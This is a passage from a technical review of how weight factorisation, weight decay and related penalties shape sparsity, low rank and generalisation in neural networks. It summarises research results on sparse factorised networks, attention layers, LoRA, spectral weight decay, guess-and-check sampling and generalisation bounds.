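When each weight $w_j$ is written as a product of $D$ factors, the identity for products of numbers gives the induced penalty $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|^{2/D}$. The smooth problem in the factors provably has the same global and local minima as the problem with this penalty, so one can minimise the smooth problem by stochastic gradient descent and then multiply the factors together.

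The two penalties are equal only for balanced factors. Kolb and colleagues call the gap between them the factor misalignment:

$$M=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\|\omega_d\|^2-\sum_j|w_j|^{2/D}.$$

Weight decay and batch noise both tend to reduce $M$. AdamW can lose much of the sparsity, because its decay acts less strongly on small balanced weights.

With three or more factors, matching minima guarantee less than they seem to, because the original problem has a great many local minima. The penalty is infinitely steep at zero, so setting any subset of the weights to zero and minimising over the rest gives a local minimum of the full problem. The result therefore depends on how training starts and proceeds.

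Initialisation is the first difficulty. In a layer with 256 inputs, a standard scheme gives each weight a standard deviation of 1/16. If four factors each start this way, their product has a standard deviation of about 0.000015, and almost no signal passes through the network. Giving each factor a standard deviation of 0.5 restores the product's standard deviation to 1/16, but most products are then close to zero and a few are very large. The kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, is $3^D$ for a product of $D$ Gaussian factors, or 81 for four factors, compared with 3 for a Gaussian weight.

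Kolb and colleagues found that weights which start too close to zero never move. Without a remedy, a ResNet-18 with ten factors per weight lost accuracy even when they applied no penalty. They therefore exclude factors that are too small or too large, which keeps the absolute value of each product between a small positive number and twice the intended standard deviation. Ziyin and Wang had reported good results from standard initialisation with two factors, but Kolb and colleagues found that it worked in only a few cases, and never with more than two factors.

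The step size also affects how sparse the network becomes. In a small fully connected network with four factors per weight, a large step size gave a solution that was 99.4 per cent sparse, while a small step size gave a dense solution with the same accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant large step size became sparse but did not generalise. Starting with a large step size and then decreasing it produced a network that was sparse and generalised. Under this schedule, the network first learned the easy patterns, then temporarily lost accuracy as its weights grew and many of them fell to zero, and finally recovered.

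To test whether raw L1 fails only because of a badly chosen threshold, Kolb and colleagues trained a small network, LeNet-300-100, on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) with 100 penalty strengths. At 80 per cent test accuracy, the two-factor network had about 350 times fewer nonzero weights than the dense network, and three factors made it up to four times sparser still. They then pruned every network further and kept the best result at each size. At 80 per cent accuracy, the raw L1 networks still needed twice as many weights as the two-factor networks and three times as many as the three-factor ones. Stochastic gradient descent on the raw penalty therefore finds worse networks, even after small leftover weights are removed.

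They also compared the method with pruning. Global magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights after training, while SNIP and SynFlow delete weights before training. The table gives the compression ratio (the total number of weights divided by the number remaining) of the sparsest network whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the dense network's.

| Method | LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-5, Kuzushiji-MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet |
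|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 141 | 52 | 466 | 484 | 60 |
| Three factors | 506 | 75 | 573 | 440 | 67 |
| Four factors | 486 | 75 | 445 | 215 | 13 |
| Magnitude pruning | 156 | 22 | 211 | 37 | 60 |
| SNIP | 76 | 17 | 140 | 28 | 18 |
| SynFlow | 141 | 21 | 210 | 46 | 24 |

Kolb and colleagues summarise their advantage over the best pruning method as two to five times. In this table it ranges from 1.1 times on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest data set, to about 10 times on CIFAR-100. More factors do not always help. Four factors do badly on Tiny ImageNet, and using more than four made training harder without increasing sparsity.

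With three or more factors, the explicit penalty is also stronger than the implicit preference it resembles. In regression, that preference is at best for a small L1 norm.

### Weight decay in attention layers

Transformers contain factorised matrices in the query-key and value-output pairs of each attention head, so ordinary weight decay puts a nuclear-norm penalty on the products of these pairs.

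Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove this for any differentiable loss $L(AB^\top)$ with the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2)$. Let $G$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to the product. At a stationary point, $GB=-\lambda A$ and $G^\top A=-\lambda B$. Multiplying the first equation on the left by $A^\top$, and the transpose of the second on the right by $B$, gives two expressions for $A^\top GB$, so $A^\top A=B^\top B$. The factors are therefore balanced, and the penalty equals $\lambda$ times the nuclear norm of the product. The local minima of the factored and nuclear-norm problems also match, if we compare only matrices of a rank the factors can represent.

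Training of large models usually stops long before it reaches a stationary point, so Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that, under gradient flow, the gap between the two objectives shrinks exponentially as long as the weights stay bounded. The pressure toward low rank can therefore begin early in training.

Decay on a single matrix does not lower the rank in this way. Suppose the target has singular values 1 and 0.2, the loss is half the squared error, and $\lambda=0.4$. Decay on two factors gives a solution with singular values 0.6 and 0, while decay on a single matrix gives about 0.71 and 0.14.

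In vision and language models, Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of both products in attention layers. They also found that this reduction can harm language models, and that setting the decay for attention layers separately from the rest helped.

It is less clear how strong the effect is at ordinary settings. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with the OLMo-2-1B architecture. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product, but the default decay left it close to full rank. They suggest that the lower rank may help explain why models trained with stronger decay are easier to adapt later.

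Theoretical work also suggests that the low-rank pressure can be useful. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) analyses one attention head whose query and key matrices are the same matrix $W$, trained on synthetic data from a model of the same form. Because the two factors are identical, they are automatically balanced, and the squared Frobenius norm of $W$ equals the nuclear norm of $WW^\top$. The paper finds that training $W$ with weight decay generalises better than training the entries of the product directly, although the direct version can represent more functions. In real attention layers, where the best product may not have low rank, the same pressure could do harm.

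Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) has the same structure, except that the product $UV^\top$ is a change to a pretrained matrix. Weight decay on the factors therefore penalises the nuclear norm of the change, not of the whole matrix. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) add the balancing term $\tfrac\mu4\|U^\top U-V^\top V\|_F^2$ for their analysis. They then remove it, which is valid because the stationary points of the ordinary penalised objective are already balanced.

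They ask how large the adapter's rank $r$ must be for every local minimum to be global. Let $r_\star$ be the rank of the best solution, and let $\delta$ measure how unevenly the loss curves along low-rank directions, with $\delta=0$ for perfectly even curvature. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{r}{r_\star}>\Bigl(\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}\Bigr)^2$$

is sufficient. If the steepest curvature is three times the gentlest, $\delta$ is 0.5 and the adapter needs more than four times the rank of the solution. The theorem requires the loss to curve upwards in all the low-rank directions considered, which is a demanding assumption for a large network.

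### Penalising the nuclear norm directly

Most matrices in a Transformer's feed-forward layers do not come in such pairs, and ordinary weight decay does not push them towards low rank. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, apply the nuclear-norm penalty to each weight matrix directly. After the optimiser has taken its step and produced a matrix $Z$ with singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, they compute

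$$W=Z-\eta\lambda\,UV^\top ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This subtracts $\eta\lambda$ from every singular value. Standard weight decay multiplies them all by $1-\eta\lambda$ instead. With $\eta\lambda=0.01$, ten applications turn singular values of 10 and 0.1 into 9.9 and 0, while standard decay turns them into about 9.04 and 0.09 and leaves their ratio unchanged.

The method needs neither factors nor balance, but like the raw L1 penalty, it overshoots zero when a singular value is smaller than $\eta\lambda$. The exact alternative sets such values to zero, but requires a full singular value decomposition at every step. Andriianov and colleagues compared the two on a model with 124 million parameters. The effective rank was almost the same, and the exact version ended with a higher validation loss. Overshooting matters less here because the singular values only need to be small enough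 for a later step to cut off, not exactly zero during training. To save compute, Andriianov and colleagues approximate $UV^\top$ with the same five-step iteration as in Muon.

The main experiments used models with the LLaMA architecture, trained from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The models had 124, 257 and 500 million parameters and were trained on about 2.5, 5.1 and 10 billion tokens (word fragments), respectively. In the 257-million-parameter model, a decay strength of 0.7 reduced the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, and raised the validation loss by 1.1 per cent.

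A matrix of low effective rank is easy to compress. Replacing a 1,280-by-1,280 matrix with two factors of rank 320 halves the number of weights. Andriianov and colleagues cut each matrix to its own effective rank, using an existing compression method called SVD-LLM, and left the word embeddings and the output layer alone. At 500 million parameters, with an allowed increase in validation loss of 4 per cent, the results were:

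| Training | Compression | Speed-up on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | 1.14 times | 1.01 times |
| Spectral weight decay | 1.89 times | 1.18 times |

The speedup is much smaller than the reduction in size because two matrix multiplications replace one. The speedup also appears only with large batches, and the figures are for a batch of 256.

Further experiments tested whether low rank limits memorisation. In one, a fully connected network of 15 million parameters was trained for 60 epochs on 3,000 MNIST images, with 60 per cent of the labels replaced at random. Accuracy on clean test images was 63.6 per cent with spectral decay, 45.8 per cent with standard decay and 45.7 per cent with no decay. For the language model BERT, where the penalty applied to the change from the pretrained weights, spectral decay's advantage over a squared penalty on the same change was at most 4.6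 points. None of these runs could use clean validation data to stop early, which might have prevented some of the memorisation.

Spectral decay worked poorly when applied late. On a model already trained with standard decay, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning with spectral decay lowered the effective rank by only 15.9 per cent and raised the validation loss by 2.46 per cent. It also worked poorly with Muon, greatly reducing the rank but sharply raising the validation loss. Muon gives all the directions in its update similar strength, which works against a penalty meant to remove the weak ones.

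### A penalty meant to imitate depth

Deeper linear networks tend to find matrices of lower rank without any penalty. Zhao tried to obtain the same result from a single matrix in *Combining Explicit and Implicit Regularization for Efficient Learning in Deep Networks* (2022), using the penalty $\|W\|_*/\|W\|_F$, the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant does not change this ratio. It is 1 for every matrix of rank one and $\sqrt r$ for a matrix whose $r$ nonzero singular values are equal.

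Differentiating the ratio shows that the penalty lowers every singular value below $\|W\|_F^2/\|W\|_*$ and raises every one above it. For singular values 2 and 1, the threshold is 5/3, so the larger grows and the smaller shrinks. Depth also widens the gaps between singular values, but by changing how fast each one moves under the gradient of the loss.

Zhao trained linear networks to complete a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5. The table gives the test error, with the effective rank of the learned matrix in brackets.

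| Optimiser and depth | No penalty | Nuclear norm | Zhao's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, depth 1 | 1.00 (79) | 0.36 (6) | 0.0000004 (5) |
| Adam, depth 3 | 0.04 (6) | 0.30 (5) | 0.0000004 (5) |
| Gradient descent, depth 1 | 0.83 (72) | 0.82 (59) | 0.81 (67) |
| Gradient descent, depth 3 | 0.00001 (5) | 0.24 (4) | 0.51 (3) |

Under Adam, the ratio penalty makes depth unnecessary. Under gradient descent, it has almost no effect at depth 1, and at depth 3 the network gets a nearly correct result without the penalty but not with it.

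Zhao attributes the difference to the way Adam rescales gradients by their size and variance. Part of it may have a simpler explanation. In a single matrix, the loss does not depend on the missing entries, so only the weak penalty changes them. Gradient descent changes them slowly, while Adam enlarges their small gradients and changes them about as fast as the observed entries. The nuclear-norm column supports this explanation. At depth 1 that problem is convex, so if both optimisers had reached the minimum with the same penalty strength, they should have found very similar matrices. Their test errors were 0.36 and 0.82, so at least one probably stopped far from the minimum.

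On MovieLens film ratings, a single matrix trained with Adam and the penalty had a test error of 0.915, compared with 1.844 for Adam alone and 2.808 for gradient descent with the penalty. Specialised recommendation methods had errors of about 0.88 to 0.96 on the same split. Zhao doubts that the penalty reproduces the implicit effect of depth, and the results support that doubt, although the penalty can replace depth under one family of optimisers.

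### Optimising the norm products of neurons

In a ReLU network, weight decay has the same minimisers, up to rescaling, as a penalty on the product $\|w\|\|v\|$ of the norms of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Yang and colleagues' PathProx algorithm trains with the product penalty. A weight matrix between two hidden layers contains the outgoing weights of one layer and the incoming weights of the next, so they group the layers in pairs to penalise each matrix only once.

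For each neuron, the algorithm takes a gradient step on the incoming weights and rescales them to length 1. It then takes a gradient step on the outgoing weights and shortens them by a fixed amount, the step size times the penalty strength. If they are shorter than that amount, it sets them to zero, which removes the neuron. If the amount is 0.01, outgoing weights of length 0.05 shrink to 0.04, and those of length 0.008 become zero. A final step equalises the total penalty across the pairs of layers.

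Yang and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent lowered the weight decay objective no faster on the norm products than it did with ordinary weight decay. Only the version with the shortening step was faster. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.8 per cent with PathProx, 90.4 per cent with ordinary decay alone, and 90.3 per cent with ordinary decay and normalised incoming weights.

About 48 per cent of the units in the PathProx network were active, whereas ordinary weight decay left all of them active. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 94.7 to 95.5 per cent with 44 per cent of the units active. The 48 and 44 per cent figures each varied by more than 10 points between runs. On MNIST, with a six-layer network, about 98 per cent of the units stayed active and accuracy did not improve.

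PathProx keeps the weight decay penalty and comes closer to minimising it in the same number of steps. The theory guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, so the method may not find the sparsest solution.

### Rebalancing without a penalty

In *Improving Deep Learning Speed and Performance Through Synaptic Neural Balance*, Alexos, Domingo and Baldi (2025) rescale neurons directly so that their incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. Their L1 version equalises the sums of absolute values instead.

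Balancing one neuron can unbalance its neighbours. Alexos and colleagues prove that balancing neurons repeatedly always leads to the same final weights, whatever the order of the neurons, because the problem is strictly convex in the logarithms of the scaling factors. They balance the network fully before training, or partially during training, with one sweep through the layers at most once per epoch.

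Unlike weight decay, rebalancing doesn't push the network towards a different function. It can still change what the network learns next, because unpenalised training favours large coefficients more strongly when the imbalance is small. Rebalancing can therefore strengthen this implicit preference, but it can't replace a penalty.

On MNIST, full balancing before training raised the accuracy of a five-layer network from 89.1 to 91.4 per cent. L1 balancing during training raised it to 96.3 per cent, compared with 95.5 per cent for an L1 penalty. These baselines are low, since Yang and colleagues reached 98.3 per cent on the same data with a six-layer network and ordinary weight decay. Much of the gain may come from faster training in networks that had not yet trained well, rather than from a better bias. On IMDB film reviews, balancing before training raised the accuracy of a recurrent network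 only from 88.26 to 88.64 per cent.

Alexos and colleagues restrict the method to homogeneous units such as ReLUs and state that it cannot apply to convolutional layers. The second restriction is stricter than necessary, because the method could rescale whole channels, as PathProx does.

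## How much of generalisation the bias of training explains

Gradient-based training tends to reach some solutions rather than others. For this bias to explain why networks predict well, most of the other solutions must predict badly. Neyshabur and colleagues assumed this in 2014 without sampling any of those solutions. On a rival view, most of the weights that fit the data also generalise, and any reasonable optimiser would do about as well as gradient descent.

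### Guessing weights until they fit

Guess-and-check tests the rival view by removing the optimiser. It draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution, the prior, and repeats until the training loss falls below a chosen threshold. The accepted weights are a single draw from the prior restricted to weights that fit the training data, so any bias towards particular solutions must come from the prior and the architecture. According to the volume hypothesis, weights that generalise make up far more of this restricted distribution than weights that do not.

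Guess-and-check is too slow for all but the smallest problems. If each random network has a 50% chance of classifying each example correctly, independently of the other examples, finding one that fits 20 examples takes about a million draws on average.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes two experimental studies that disagree. Chiang and colleagues found in 2023 that guess-and-check generalised about as well as gradient descent and did better in wider networks. Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in that protocol. In their own experiments, guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent, and extra width helped only gradient descent. They also found that depth hurt both methods, but they stated this result cautiously, which conflicts with extensive evidence that deep networks generalise better than shallow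 ones.

In ResNet-9 runs by Das and colleagues, test accuracy under stochastic gradient descent varied widely with the initialisation scale, although training accuracy was nearly perfect throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that any optimiser would suffice. The volume hypothesis is narrower, since it concerns typical random weights.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues study a model simple enough to prove results about. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements of it, using a product of weight matrices with an optional activation between them. The hidden layers are wide enough to represent any matrix. The generalisation loss is the average squared error on measurements perpendicular to those in the training data.

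A 2-by-2 example shows why width matters. Suppose every entry of the true matrix is 1 and we know three of them. If the matrix has rank one, the fourth entry must also be 1. A two-layer linear network with one hidden unit can produce only rank-one matrices, so guess-and-check gets the fourth entry nearly right. With many hidden units, each entry is a sum of many small random terms, and the four entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. The three known entries then carry no information about the fourth, so guess-and-check fills it with a random number centred on zero.

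The general theorem covers activations with $\sigma(-s)=-\sigma(s)$, such as tanh or no activation at all. As the width $k$ grows, the probability that guess-and-check reaches a given generalisation loss approaches the probability that a single random draw, made without using the data, reaches it. With Gaussian weights, the two probabilities differ by at most order $1/\sqrt k$.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had proved that gradient descent, by contrast, recovers the matrix from very small starting weights with a probability that tends to one as the width grows. Their proof covers two linear layers and measurements that nearly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. Alexander and colleagues believe the two results together give the first proven case in which guess-and-check is worse than gradient descent.

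Depth has the opposite effect on guess-and-check. In a product of many random square matrices, the largest singular value outgrows the others exponentially, so the product is close to rank one. In the 2-by-2 example, a sufficiently deep network of fixed width would therefore fill the missing entry with a number close to 1.

Alexander and colleagues prove a result of this kind for linear networks with Gaussian weights, rescaled so that the product has norm one. They assume that the true matrix has rank one and norm one, and that the measurements nearly preserve the size of every matrix of rank at most two. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two, so under the second assumption two rank-one matrices with the same measurements must be nearly equal. The 2-by-2 example fails this assumption, since a matrix whose only nonzero entry is the missing one gives zero on every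 measurement. Under these assumptions, the probability that the generalisation loss exceeds a constant times the training threshold is at most of order $1/d$ at depth $d$.

Guess-and-check succeeds here because products of many random matrices and the true matrix both have rank one, or nearly so. The theorem does not cover true matrices of higher rank.

The experiments used 5-by-5 matrices of rank one, 15 measurements and eight runs per setting. With two layers, guess-and-check got worse as the width grew, until it was no better than a random draw. Gradient descent did well at every width, though less well with the leaky ReLU than with tanh or no activation. With the width fixed at five, guess-and-check improved with depth, up to ten layers, and approached gradient descent. Alexander and colleagues could not test the ordinary ReLU, because it sets so many entries to zero that guess-and-check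 needed too many draws.

The width theorem keeps the training threshold fixed as the width grows, so guess-and-check might still generalise well with a stricter threshold at each width. An additional result rules this out, but under much stronger assumptions. The width and depth theorems also use different priors, because only the depth theorem rescales the product. They therefore do not describe the same network growing in both width and depth.

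### Small networks inside large ones

ReLU networks with biases have another source of good random solutions. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights all lie between $-M$ and $M$. Their learning rule picks uniformly at random among all the weights that fit $n$ training labels to within a tolerance $\tau$. They assume that some smaller ReLU network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, matches the true function to within $\tau/2$. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the randomly chosen network is off by more than $\tau$ is then at most about

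$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

up to logarithms and a factor for the numbers of inputs and outputs. The large network has roughly $W^2D$ weights, so the bound improves on counting weights when $wd$ is smaller than $W$.

The proof compares two volumes in the space of weights. Suppose the large network has width 100 and ten layers, and the small one has width 5. We can place a copy of the small network in five neurons of each layer and give the other 95 strongly negative biases, so that they always output zero. These idle neurons have no effect on the next layer, so their outgoing weights, which are 9,500 of the 10,000 between two layers, can take any value. The other 500 must stay within a narrow range. Of these, 25 copy the small network, and 475 lead from it to idle neurons and must be small enough to keep them idle.

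If the narrow range is a hundredth of the allowed one, a fraction $100^{-5000}$, or about $e^{-23{,}000}$, of all weight settings keeps the 5,000 constrained weights within it (ignoring biases and the input and output layers). Networks that fit the data but have a high error can be rarer still. A network that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability $0.9^n$, which falls below $e^{-23{,}000}$ at about 220,000 examples. Beyond that, almost all the weights that fit belong to networks with an error below 10 per cent. If all 100,000 weights had to stay within a narrow range, the same calculation would require about 4.4 million examples.

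Buzaglo and colleagues had used this argument in 2024 for weights restricted to a finite set of values, where the copies can be exact. Exact copies have zero volume when the weights are continuous, so Madhow and Wang had to show that slightly altered copies still work. Errors in early layers can grow in later ones, which narrows the permitted range and adds the factor $d$ to the bound.

Norms reappear in one application of the theorem. For functions that a very wide network with one hidden layer can compute, Madhow and Wang use the Barron norm $Q$. It is the smallest average of $|a|(\|b\|_1+|c|)$ over neurons with outgoing weight $a$, incoming weights $b$ and bias $c$, so it closely resembles the cost of a function under weight decay with penalised biases. With $p$ inputs and a suitably chosen depth, the squared error of a random fit is at most about

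$$Q^2\left(\frac Wn\right)^{\frac{p+3}{2p+3}} .$$

A low norm can guarantee good predictions even when neither the optimiser nor a penalty favours low-norm solutions. If a trained network computes a low-norm function and predicts well, we cannot conclude that the bias of training was responsible.

For a fixed number of examples, the bound grows with $W$ and eventually exceeds one, after which it guarantees nothing. It is therefore consistent with the failure of guess-and-check at large width, but does not explain the 2014 experiment, in which test error fell as the network became wider.

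Wrong labels weaken the guarantee further. If $m$ of the $n$ labels are wrong, the bound gains a term of about $Wdm/n$, which is at least one at width 100 when 1% of the labels are wrong.

Madhow and Wang describe their learning rule as unrealistic. The rule isolates the architecture's contribution, but gradient descent does not sample uniformly from the weights that fit the training data, and the theorem does not show that the solutions gradient descent finds resemble typical ones.

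### Estimating a penalty from trained weights

Rudoler and colleagues try to measure the bias of training directly, with a method called gradient matching. At a minimum of a loss $L$ plus a penalty $R$, the two gradients cancel:

$$-\nabla L(\theta)=\nabla R(\theta).$$

The method assumes that the trained weights are a minimum of the loss $L$ plus some unknown penalty. The user proposes a family of penalties, and the method finds the one whose gradient is closest to $-\nabla L$. The quality of the fit is the fraction of the squared length of $\nabla L$ that this penalty's gradient accounts for.

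Ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$, is the simplest case. The condition becomes $-\nabla L=\lambda\theta$. For the equation $2x_1+x_2=2$ with $\lambda=1$, the penalised loss has its minimum at $\theta=(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$. The gradient of $L$ there is $(-\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$, which is exactly $-\theta$, as the condition requires.

The same example shows that a penalty can fit well even if training did not use it. Gradient flow from the origin, with no penalty, passes through $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$ on its way to (0.8, 0.4). If we stop it there, which has the same effect as the penalty, gradient matching again gives $\lambda=1$ with a perfect fit. An L1 penalty, which neither procedure used, also fits well, accounting for 90 per cent of the squared gradient at its best strength of 0.5.

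The match is only between gradients at the trained weights, so it cannot distinguish two penalties that have the same gradient there. Rudoler and colleagues recommend a stronger test, retraining with the estimated penalty in place of the feature under study and checking whether the result is the same. Even a matching result would show only that the two procedures are equivalent in that setting.

Ali and colleagues proved that, for linear regression, stopping gradient descent after $t$ steps gives the exact solution of a problem with a quadratic penalty $\theta^\top\Lambda\theta$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ depends on the data and shrinks as $t$ grows. With ten coefficients, $\Lambda$ has 55 unknown entries, but one trained model gives only ten equations. Rudoler and colleagues therefore recovered the full matrix by combining runs with the same inputs and stopping step but different true coefficients.

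They also fitted a diagonal matrix, with only ten unknowns, to a single run. The fitted matrix differed from the true $\Lambda$, but retraining with it as an explicit penalty gave exactly the same weights as early stopping.

Gradient matching can also compare training steps with those of gradient flow. Barrett and Dherin had shown that gradient descent with step size $h$ approximately follows gradient flow on the loss plus $\tfrac h4\|\nabla L\|^2$. Rudoler and colleagues used this formula to check their estimates. For a coefficient $x=uv$, the added term is $\tfrac h4g^2(u^2+v^2)$, where $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $x$. It acts like weight decay of strength $hg^2/2$ and reduces the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ at the rate $hg^2$, which agrees with the earlier calculation for finite steps.

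The method was less successful with dropout. Theory for linear models suggests that dropout acts like a squared penalty that adapts to the data. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 ReLU networks on MNIST with various dropout rates and fitted a plain squared penalty to each. The penalty explained little of the loss gradient. They then took ten networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.3 and retrained them without dropout from the same starting weights.

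| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| No dropout, no penalty | 97.86% |
| No dropout, estimated squared penalty | 97.85% |

The estimated penalty reproduced none of the benefit of dropout. Its strength was only about $10^{-9}$, as expected, because the networks classified every training example correctly and the loss gradient was almost zero.

Most of the theory of balanced weights describes solutions that fit the data exactly. With a squared loss, the gradient is zero at every such solution. For $2x_1+x_2=2$, the estimated strength is zero at both (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0), so gradient matching at the end of training cannot show why training reached one rather than the other.

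### What a small Schatten norm buys

If the trained weights do have low rank or a small norm, generalisation bounds can be used to assess how much that helps. They put an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the expected loss on new examples and the average loss on the training examples. This limit depends on the size of the weights in a norm-based bound and on their number in a parameter-counting bound.

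*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* combines the two kinds. A linear classifier with $C$ classes and $d$ inputs has $Cd$ weights, which suggests that it needs about $Cd$ examples. A weight matrix of rank $r$ is the product of a $C\times r$ matrix and an $r\times d$ matrix, so about $r(C+d)$ examples should be enough. The paper proves a bound of this order, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 classes, 2,000 inputs and rank 10, the estimate falls from about two million examples to about 30,000.

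Few trained matrices have exactly low rank, so the proof uses the Schatten quasi-norm. The proof splits the singular values at a threshold $t$. If $\sum_i\sigma_i^p\le S$, at most $S/t^p$ of them exceed $t$, and these form a low-rank matrix whose parameters can be counted. The remainder has a small Frobenius norm, so a norm-based argument covers it. The best threshold balances the two parts' contributions to the bound.

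For a linear network of depth $L$, the natural choice is $p=2/L$, because the squared weight norm is then at least $L\sum_i\sigma_i^p$. The paper uses this to state the bound in terms of the weights. The norm terms in the two versions are equal only when the weights are balanced. For a single coefficient $x=uv=4$, the weight-based bound requires about 65 per cent more examples at $(u,v)=(4,1)$ than at $(2,2)$, although both compute the same function.

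In a network with activations, width $W$, depth $L$ and weight matrices of rank $r$, the bound requires about $WrL^2$ examples, compared with $W^2L^2$ from counting all the parameters. Each layer can have its own value of $p$ between 0 and 2, chosen after training. At $p=0$ the bound depends on the exact rank, and on the size of the weights only through logarithms. Larger values of $p$ take advantage of many small but nonzero singular values, but they add a factor that grows with the product of the layers' largest singular values.

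The paper states that these bounds are vacuous for large networks, meaning that they allow an error rate of 100 per cent, unless one optimises them aggressively. With $W=1{,}000$, $L=10$ and $r=20$, they require two million examples before any constants or logarithms, while MNIST has 60,000 training images.

The experiments compare the new bounds with earlier ones rather than with actual errors. One set used networks with three nonlinear hidden layers, between 300 and 700 units wide, trained on MNIST. As the width grew, the new bounds rose more slowly than the earlier ones, while the measured gap between training and test performance stayed roughly constant. The comparisons leave out logarithmic factors, and those on CIFAR-10 also leave out constants, so they are evidence of how the bounds change with width but not of their numerical values.

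The MNIST experiments were also designed to encourage low rank, with four linear layers before each nonlinear one and the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90 per cent or more. The results therefore show how much low rank tightens a bound when the training setup produces it, and the paper notes that smaller networks and layers do not always have it. Even when the rank stays fixed, the bound grows in proportion to the width, so low rank in this form can explain why extra width does little harm but not why it lowers test error.
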